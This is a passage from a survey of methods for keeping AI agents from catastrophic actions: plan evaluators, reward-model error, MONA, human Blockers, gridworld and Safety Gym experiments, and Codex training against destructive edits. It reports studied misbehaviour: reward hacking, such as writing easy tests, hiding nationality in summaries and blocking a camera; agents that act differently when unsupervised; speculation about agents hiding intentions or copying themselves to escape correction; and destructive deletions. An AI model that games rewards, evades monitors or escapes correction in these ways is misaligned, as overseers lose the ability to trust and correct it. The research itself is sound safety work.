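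Suppose an evaluator predicts the outcome of a harmful plan correctly 95% of the time and recognises a correctly predicted harm as bad 95% of the time. If it stops a plan only when it does both, it stops 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of harmful plans and lets about 10% through. If the agent proposes five different harmful variants and the evaluator judges each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9025^5, or about 40%.

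The chance stays at about 10% if the system stops after the first rejection and calls a person. It also stays near 10% if all five variants depend on the same fact, such as whether a backup exists, because an evaluator that is wrong about the backup will probably approve all of them. But that kind of error is harder to fix by adding checks, because a second evaluator that reads the same misleading backup log is likely to make the same mistake.

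Rare harmful plans add up over many jobs. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that proposes 10,000 plans will produce about 10 harmful ones. On average, about one of those passes review, and the chance that at least one does is about 62%.

Suppose the evaluator can detect unfamiliar situations, and refers 80% of the harmful plans it would otherwise approve to a person who judges them correctly. Only about 2% of harmful plans then pass, and the chance that at least one of five independent variants passes falls from 40% to about 9%. If the evaluator also refers 5% of harmless plans, the person has to review about 500 of them unnecessarily in every 10,000 plans.

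This third ability may be the hardest to build. One common method trains several models separately and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Leike and colleagues called this method a very strong baseline in 2018, but thought that handling unfamiliar inputs reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide. Models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

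### Why search favours overrated plans

The figures above describe how often an evaluator is wrong about a given plan. Choosing the highest-scoring plan makes the problem worse, because overrated plans are more likely to be chosen. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the evaluator's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The chosen plan will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, or about 3.2 points if there are 1,000 plans.

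A single large error by the evaluator can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the evaluator misses one catastrophic plan in 1,000 and gives each plan it misses the top score because deleting a database frees so much space. If a search covers 1,000 catastrophic plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it finds at least one the evaluator has missed, in which case the planner chooses that plan over every safe one.

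Lukas (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describes a proof of a similar result for policies trained with a reward model. The proof covers any reward model whose average error on its training distribution is at most ε, and a policy that maximizes the reward this model assigns. Lukas and his co-authors call the distribution "safe" if every such reward model produces a policy whose true regret stays below a chosen limit.

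If the training distribution includes every action in every situation, a small enough ε ensures safety. But the rarer the rarest action in the data, the smaller ε must be. If that action makes up one example in a billion, the average error may have to be about one in a billion or less, which could take an infeasible amount of training.

For any fixed limit ε on the reward model's average error, the data distribution is unsafe if some harmful policy uses only actions that are rare enough in the data. Suppose deletions of a backup's key file make up one example in 100,000, and the reward model gives them the highest possible score instead of the lowest. If errors are measured as a fraction of the range of scores, this mistake adds only 0.00001 to the average error. With a limit of 0.001, the reward model could be right about everything else and meet the limit, yet still make deleting the key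 file the best action.

In some problems, no training distribution is safe. Suppose the reward model's permitted error, ε, is 1%, and there are 101 harmful policies with no actions in common. Their shares of the training data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy has a share below 1%. The reward model can overrate all of that policy's actions without exceeding the permitted error. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that could answer a dangerous question in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one of these styles will be very rare in the training data.

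The paper also proves that the problem can remain when training penalises a policy for moving too far from a reference policy, as training on human feedback usually does. These worst-case results show that a reward model can have a low average error and still be disastrous, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures the theory explains.

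A system can reduce the danger by optimising less. In quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015, the system picks at random from, for example, the top-scoring 1% of the plans that a person might produce. If one in a million of the person's plans is catastrophic, at most one in 10,000 of the system's choices will be, even if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1%. But this also rules out plans that no person would have thought of.

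Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't make agents aim for high evaluations of their plans. Such an agent benefits as much from a plan that fools the evaluator as from a good plan, and it gets better at finding both as it becomes more capable. An agent that cares about the customer records themselves has no reason to choose a plan that only appears to protect them.

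One reply to Turner's objection is that people can improve the evaluator along with the agent, for example by giving the evaluator access to whatever the agent knows. Another is that an agent with its own values must also compare plans, so errors in those values could mislead it in the same way. Turner answers that such an agent doesn't have to search for whatever its values would rate highest, and can steer away from thoughts it expects to mislead it. This would avoid the problem if designers could reliably give an agent such values, but they don't yet know how. His objection is weaker against an evaluator that only filters plans and never supplies the agent's goal, although a wide search can still find the filter's mistakes by accident.

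### A bound on the probability of harm

An evaluator could allow for its own ignorance by considering several theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can overrule that member. If the committee uses the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk, but one badly mistaken member could block every action. The evaluator therefore needs to decide which theories are plausible enough to include.

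The evaluator starts with a probability for each theory and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose a coding agent plans to delete a database, and the evaluator has three theories left.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 90% | 0.1% |
| The backup is slightly out of date | 9% | 2% |
| There is no backup | 1% | 90% |

The average risk is about 1.2%, so an evaluator that uses the average and accepts risks of up to 5% allows the deletion, while one that uses whichever of the three theories gives the highest risk rejects it.

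Under the rule Bengio and colleagues propose, a theory counts if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α at 5%, the third theory doesn't count because its share is only 1%. The highest risk under the remaining theories is then 2%, so the evaluator allows the deletion. With α at 0.5%, the third theory counts and the evaluator rejects the deletion.

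If α is less than δ·w, where w is the probability the evaluator initially gave to the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the theories that count is never below the true risk at any point in the run. If w is 0.001 and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be less than 0.00001, so the evaluator has to include some very improbable theories. The guarantee holds even when the data depend on the agent's past actions, and it doesn't require the agent to try anything dangerous to learn.

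However, the true theory must be on the list, and the evaluator must calculate the probabilities correctly. It also needs data that carry information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. They point out that as long as the records are accurate, a theory about when harm occurs makes the same predictions as a theory about when the system records harm. The data can't be used to tell which theory is right. With a small enough α, the evaluator is likely to take both into account, so a system that classes tampering with the records as harmful could still avoid its first attempt at tampering.

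Bengio and colleagues tested their rule in a simulated game with ten actions. A hidden list of ten ones and zeros determines the average reward of each action. The game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each version of the evaluator.

With α close to 0, the evaluator rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like an evaluator that used the average risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rule balances safety and usefulness better than averaging the risk does.

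Even an evaluator that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93%.

The game has only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a computer can check all of them. Realistic theories of a server, let alone a company, are far too numerous and complex to check this way. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and find cautious theories quickly, but the theorem doesn't cover a network's errors. They also worry that the agent proposing the actions could learn to find loopholes in the estimates. They list too much caution as another open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful.

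### Training on foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses judgements made in advance to train the agent, while the other methods use them to filter its plans. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want, particularly hacks that take several steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises its present reward plus the rewards it expects later. In MONA, it maximises only

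r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead but must not base the approval on what actually happens afterwards.

Suppose a coding agent edits the program that measures free disk space, and later earns 100 points because the program overstates the free space. Ordinary training gives the edit credit for those points, so the agent learns to make it. Under MONA, the edit's reward depends only on the overseer's opinion of it at the time. If the edit looks useless, training gives the agent no reason to repeat it, even if the overseer doesn't realise it is part of a trick.

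Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better code.

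In the second setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality, while the MONA model's decisions hardly changed.

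The third setting was a grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that planned far enough ahead could block the camera with one box and get reward for pushing in both. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well, but for some range of planning lengths it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

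These settings are deliberately artificial. The first two have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The results support the claim that MONA removes a particular incentive, but they don't show how it would perform on long, realistic tasks.

The source of the approval also matters, because approval based on outcomes can bring the problem back even when a model is trained to look only one step ahead. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries.

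Because approval doesn't depend on the result, an overseer can give it before a command runs. This is an advantage when harm is irreversible, since the agent can learn that deleting a database is bad without deleting one. But MONA does not prevent harm that takes a single step. If the overseer mistakes the live database for a cache, the agent gets approval for deleting it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step well below the size that could do unacceptable damage, but a coding agent can do such damage with one short command. They also prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approval for the present step, for example by making a bad action look good.

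MONA reduces performance because the agent can't learn useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they expected people to be able to detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. They expected this to become harder as systems improved.

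### Whether experience can correct the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that agents should rely much more on the results of their actions. They say that if human judges rate actions without seeing the consequences, an agent can't discover better strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a cooking assistant's on whether the user liked the cake.

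Silver and Sutton accept that maximising a single measurement wouldn't give users what they want. They propose a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward according to the user's goal, and a system that adjusts this network based on how satisfied users say they are. They expect this to help identify and correct any misalignment, so that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of independent learning. They also want agents to plan with a world model, and to keep correcting that model as they gain experience.

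Steven Byrnes, who raised a similar objection to LeCun's fixed costs, agrees that agents of this kind could become very capable, but he does not agree that the proposal would make them safe. He argues that adjusting how the reward combines a hundred measurements doesn't help if every possible combination leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous. For example, an agent rewarded for the user's fitness might force the user to exercise, and one rewarded for reported satisfaction might force the user to report being satisfied.

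Byrnes's deeper objection is to what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend on what the agent does and what happens in the world, but not on what the agent is thinking. An agent earns the same reward whether it behaves well because it cares about people or because someone is watching. He expects the usual cycle of noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward to work for some time, but to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another machine.

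He also points out that an agent judges new plans by what it has already learned to value, and that the reward can change those values only after the agent carries out the plan. If the plan is to edit the reward or to escape, the correction comes too late. He compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug they have never tried. The drug would feel rewarding if they took it, but they refuse it because of what they value now.

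Silver and Sutton's approach is reasonable for harm that people can repair. If an assistant recommends an exercise that hurts the user's knee, a complaint can change the next recommendation. A complaint about a deleted database changes the reward only after the records are gone. It might still protect other companies that use the same agent, but not if the agent deletes all their databases in the same hour. A world model that predicts the loss doesn't solve this on its own, because the reward must already count the loss as bad when the agent chooses. That information would have to come from human judgement in advance or from earlier, smaller losses.

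Byrnes's argument doesn't provide this protection either. He thinks a solution probably exists but says nobody knows how to write one. It may involve rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts, as he believes human social feelings do. His example of how people avoid fatal mistakes is the fear of heights, which evolved because falls had killed others. It lets a person learn to stay away from cliffs without falling off one first. Neither side offers experimental evidence about catastrophes. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments support Byrnes on one point, since in two of their settings training on outcomes taught a model to exploit its reward in ways that didn't show in the reward itself. But Byrnes considers their method, MONA, too limiting, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

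### How capable the evaluator has to be

An evaluator doesn't always need to be as capable as the agent it judges. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They compare this to finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to its start. Finding such a route can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick.

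The comparison with checking a route is less helpful for plans, because the evaluator must also predict what a plan will do. Leike and colleagues give introducing a new gene into an ecosystem as an example of an outcome that is hard to evaluate because its effects are delayed. An evaluator that can recognise a ruined ecosystem immediately may still fail to predict that a plan would ruin one, and so approve it.

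Making the agent prove that its plan is safe can reduce what the evaluator has to predict. For example, the evaluator could refuse every deletion unless the agent has first restored the backup on a separate machine and compared the restored copy with the original. Checking that comparison takes much less skill than writing the restoration program. But the evaluator still has to know what evidence is sufficient, and it will reject good plans that it can't understand.

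A weak evaluator is riskier when the agent learns from the evaluator's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, until a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If ordinary training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner finds something, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses the ransomware. The same scanner might work well against an agent that is never trained on the scan results.

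Christiano therefore wants a powerful agent to be judged by a more competent team of people and AI systems. Leike and colleagues propose building up this help in stages, where agents trained on narrower tasks help people judge the next agent. To evaluate a novel, for instance, a person could rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the first assistants' mistakes would grow from one stage to the next.

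An evaluator's information can matter more than its capability. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, a second instance of the same model that sees the same files is likely to make the same mistake. A much simpler program would catch the error if it could look up which database the company's website is using.

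## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Researchers can let an agent cause thousands of disasters in a game or simulator and count them, because a restart undoes the damage. They also decide what counts as a disaster. The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used agents far less capable than today's. These experiments are still useful because each tests a particular way of learning to avoid harm, and newer work builds on them.

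### Forgetting a disaster

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that agents based on neural networks can learn from bad scores to avoid a disaster, then forget about it and cause it again.

The agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the total future reward of each action and trains on a store of past experiences. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, uneventful steps fill the store and the old disasters drop out. The network's estimates for dangerous states can then drift until the agent enters one again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty is stored with the disaster and drops out with it.

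The simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus some noise. The reward is higher further up the hill, but a player who goes past either end falls off, which is the catastrophe. A good policy is to move left above a certain height and right below it. The DQN learned such a policy quickly. With more training, it switched to always moving right, which takes the player over the edge within about 75 moves.

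Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few moves. Half of its training examples come from a permanent store of states that preceded earlier catastrophes. The agent's reward estimates fall in proportion to the predicted danger. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Training the ordinary DQN on its stored catastrophes more often did not help.

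The warning must also come early enough for the agent to recover. In Cart-Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and dropping the pole or driving off the screen counts as a catastrophe. When the fear model predicted catastrophes only five moves ahead, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because five moves were too few, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to 20 moves.

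Lipton and colleagues also tested their method on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored more points and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score without reducing deaths, perhaps because the agent had learned to trade lives for points. They don't state how many times they repeated each training run, so it is hard to judge how much of this was luck.

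They prove that the fear penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best policy spends at most 1% of its time in dangerous states. With the penalty weight of 0.5 they used for Atari, the agent loses at most 0.005 points per step. With the weight of 40 they used for Adventure Seeker, it loses at most 0.4 points per step.

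A fear model learns from catastrophes the agent has already caused, so it can prevent repeats but not the first catastrophe. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) is a later example of research on learned fear.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same forgetting in Pong, a simple tennis game. They defined moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, and a separate program blocked every such move, so they could count attempts without letting any succeed. An agent that had mastered the game still made about 1.2 attempts per 100 games, and about 8 when it always chose its most probable action. When they switched off learning, these rates fell to 0.3 and zero respectively. While learning was on, the probability of a catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that passes a safety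 test with its policy frozen can therefore become dangerous again if it goes on learning.

### Side effects and water

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine tiny worlds in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent sees its reward, but not a second score that measures what the researchers want. The researchers trained two standard agents, Rainbow and A2C, 20 times in each world, with a different random seed and a million steps for each run. They dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training sometimes collapsed. This makes average performance easier to compare, but it could remove the runs that matter most to someone worried about rare disasters.

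In the side-effects world, as in the box task that Krakovna and colleagues used, the shortest route to the goal leaves a box stuck in a corner. On a slightly longer route, the agent can push the box sideways and leave it movable. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. For the same task, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35 for the short route, and 43 on both for the longer route. Rainbow and A2C learned to earn a high reward regardless of whether they could move the box back. More training probably would not fix this, because the short route earns two more points of reward.

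Even when an agent experiences a penalty, it can learn to avoid the penalized action only when the penalty applies. In another of these worlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut across a marked tile, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. Both agents learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

In the safe-exploration world, a robot on an island must reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step, the agent also receives its distance from the nearest water, so it has enough information to avoid the water from the start. Both agents eventually learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither had a mechanism for treating the distance as a constraint.

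Leike and colleagues also tested whether agents remain cautious when their environment changes. They trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. In the new layout, Rainbow agents scored −72.5 on average and A2C agents scored −78.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

Researchers now use these worlds to test language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model receives a text version of the grid and a list of actions, but no description of the goal, the reward or what is unsafe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also hides the safety objective, so the agent must learn it from experience. It adds five realistic versions of the tasks, including a database migration.

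### Violations during training and after it

The agents on the island ignored their constraint, but constrained reinforcement learning builds constraints into the learning algorithm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced the first such method for neural networks that is guaranteed to nearly meet the constraints at every update. The method calculates the penalty for unsafe behaviour from scratch each time it changes the policy, whereas the Lagrangian methods described earlier carry the penalty over and adjust it gradually.

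OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods like these. The aim is agents that stay safe while still learning, such as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym's three robots, Point, Car and Doggo, which turn and move towards a goal while trying not to enter unsafe areas.

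*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents 18 tasks that give an agent a reward for doing the task and a separate signal for running into hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a safe route. Ray and colleagues also trained agents without constraints, to check that learning the task well doesn't make an agent safe. To their surprise, constrained policy optimisation did poorly compared with the simpler Lagrangian methods, despite its theoretical guarantee.

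That comparison covers only the algorithms of its time. Adam Stooke and colleagues later made the Lagrangian penalty depend on the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as on past violations, which made training on Safety Gym more stable. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) proposed a simpler method with an approximate limit on the worst violation at any point in training, and reported better performance on simulated walking robots.

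Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements:

- how well the final agent does the task
- how well the final agent meets its constraints
- the average cost over the whole of training

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms only by the final agent's reward and safety violations. This leaves out the harm done during training, which can be most of the total. Suppose one delivery robot has 5,000 collisions while it learns and none afterwards, while another has 50 while it learns and then one in every 1,000 trips. If both learn in a simulator that matches the real streets, the first robot is safer, because its collisions hurt nobody. If they learn on real streets, the second robot causes fewer collisions in total until it has made about 5 million trips after training.

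A single figure for both periods would not show which robot to choose, because the choice depends on where the training takes place. Averages can also make serious harm look small. If the first robot trains for 10 million steps, its 5,000 collisions average only 0.0005 per step. If a collision can kill someone, the most important measure during real-world training may be whether any collision occurred.

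Ray and colleagues argue that a separate safety cost could also carry over between jobs better than a reward does, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a factory robot is building. They discuss the objection that designers still have to specify the cost correctly, and reply that an agent could learn it from people.

### A person who blocks the action

*Trial without Error* aimed to have an agent learn a whole game without causing a single catastrophe. A human overseer watched every action the agent proposed. If an action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one before it reached the game and gave the agent a penalty, so the agent could learn what was unacceptable without the catastrophe happening.

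Two of the researchers did this job for about 4.5 hours at the start of training, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. Saunders and colleagues set it to block doubtful actions too, because missing a catastrophe was worse than stopping a harmless move.

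| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties but could still take the catastrophic action. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely, and they scored worse than the agents with a Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could get in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worth it. The graphs show averages and standard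 errors, but Saunders and colleagues don't say how many training runs they did.

They deliberately chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. On a company's server, an overseer could block a command to delete a database just before it runs, but this would not prevent a loss that began when the agent switched off the backups a month earlier.

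The Blocker from Pong also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues used it with other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden part of the screen. Preventing catastrophes was harder in Road Runner, where an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1 and can score more points there than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The Blocker probably missed this strategy because the position looked unlike its training examples.

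Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained version reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. But even one death per 10,000 frames means about 100 deaths in a million frames. The agent, which had no plan to deceive the Blocker, found the gap through random exploration and learned to return because it earned extra points there.

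A human overseer needs far longer to train a Blocker when the agent rarely attempts catastrophic actions. In Pong, the overseer took about 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophic attempt, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of such attempts. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophic attempt, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

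Harder games would take even more work. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching it would take a person at least a year. Among other remedies, they suggest having agents look for catastrophes early in training and calling the overseer only when the agent enters unfamiliar situations.

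Later work applies human intervention to physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, including one that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Most of them need someone to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives this job to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, though people can still take over in an emergency. An overseer that keeps learning might adapt to a new trick like the one in Road Runner, but only if it gets some sign that the trick is harmful.

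### Asking people about disasters that haven't happened

Saunders and colleagues also suggested that an agent with a good world model could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has been exposed to. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues tested a version of this idea called ReQueST. It generates imagined behaviour for a person to label, then trains a reward model on the labels before the agent starts its task.

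The system first needs a world model, or dynamics model, to produce realistic behaviour for a person to judge. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random exploration, which can itself lead to unsafe states. They point out that many later tasks can share the same model, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random exploration.

The system then searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

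- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, since a label there is likely to teach them something
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which can reveal that the reward model overrates something bad
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which adds unsafe states that a competent agent would seldom reach
- behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled

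The person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The system retrains the reward model and repeats the process until the person is satisfied. The agent then uses the reward model and the dynamics model to plan its real actions.

Reddy and colleagues replaced human labellers with programs that always gave the correct label, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. In one task, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started near the goal during training, but in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the test. Methods that could only use labels for behaviour in the training world never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

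This task suited ReQueST unusually well because Reddy and colleagues designed it to require a search that could place the imagined agent anywhere in the square, even where no sequence of actions would take it. ReQueST also did better than the other methods in a car-racing game where leaving the road was unsafe, but there it worked best when the search kept to sequences that were possible according to the dynamics model. A real person may be unable to judge a very unrealistic image.

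Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with real people. Their agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to eat three apples. In one version, falling off the edge of the arena was unsafe. To train the dynamics model, 20 contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. The model learned to predict what the agent would see after a sequence of actions, accurately enough for a person to recognise a cliff edge in the predicted video.

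The reward model took another 10 hours of human work. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and became negative near an edge. Rahtz and colleagues also added a programmed bonus for eating an apple, because an agent that followed the curves alone would have walked up to an apple and stayed there. To act, the agent imagined 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first half of the best one and planned again.

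In each version of the arena, Rahtz and colleagues ran the ReQueST agent 15 times, for 100 episodes per run, and trained a standard reinforcement learning agent 10 times. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls. Contractors caused all of those falls by mistake while collecting data, and the finished agent fell very few times. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell off in about half its episodes.

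Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and retrained the models with new human feedback. The new agent was about as safe, so the dynamics model did not need falls in its training data. It only had to produce views from near the edge, because people had marked those views as bad.

Some disasters can't be seen coming in this way. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping the model generalises to porcelain. They also doubt that enough people could safely explore tasks such as flying a helicopter, which only a few experts can do.

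In another version of the arena, touching either of two red blocks was unsafe. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between the blocks, so it learned to push them apart. This kept its reward high until the episode ended, but the agent hardly did the task. The ReQueST agent learned from human judgements instead of this reward, and it was the only one that could do the task. But it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the cliff version, especially in smaller arenas where the blocks were harder to avoid.

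### Disasters chosen in advance

In a simulation, researchers can let a robot fall off a cliff 900 times, then train it again with one change to see whether the number drops. No company could do that with a real robot. But in all these experiments, the researchers knew in advance what the disaster was. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, although the game normally allows it. Zero catastrophes in this experiment means only that the agent avoided that area, and doesn't rule out kinds of harm the researchers hadn't thought of.

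Leike and colleagues wrote a separate hidden score for each gridworld. They consider finding general versions of these scores mostly an open problem, and warn that tests can reveal a safety problem but can't prove there isn't one. Human feedback has a similar limit. Rahtz and colleagues expect that people can recognise unsafe states in most current tasks, but that future systems may tamper with their reward in ways people can't recognise.

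## Language-model agents trained not to take destructive actions

The agents in those simulated worlds learned from disasters that a restart could undo. OpenAI trains Codex, its family of coding agents, in a similar way. People then use the trained models on real files, where restarting won't reverse a mistake, so any caution the models learned in training must carry over to real use.

### Training with a simulated user

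A coding agent can destroy data while following a harmless-sounding request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on one of these models, gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". An agent may carry out the second request with a command that returns a project to the last version committed to Git, the program most programmers use to keep old versions of their code. The command erases any uncommitted edits. Git can restore anything that was committed, but it usually has no copy of those edits.

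OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during a task. For example, an agent rewriting a settings file might restore its own version and erase a line the user had added. OpenAI therefore had a "user model" make conflicting edits while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked on its reinforcement learning tasks, and rewarded the Codex model if it didn't revert them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for the next two Codex models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the model would resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

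Nobody needs the simulated user's edits, so a model can erase them thousands of times without harming anyone. The model still learns from the reward it experiences. The simulated user can also create a conflict in every run, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait months for rare attempts at the forbidden action, as Saunders and colleagues would have had to with their trained Pong agent.

It is less clear which rule the model learns. In these runs, it gets the same reward whether it follows "don't revert edits that appear while you are working" or "don't destroy work that somebody may need". Only the second rule protects a database that existed before the agent started.

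### What the scores measure

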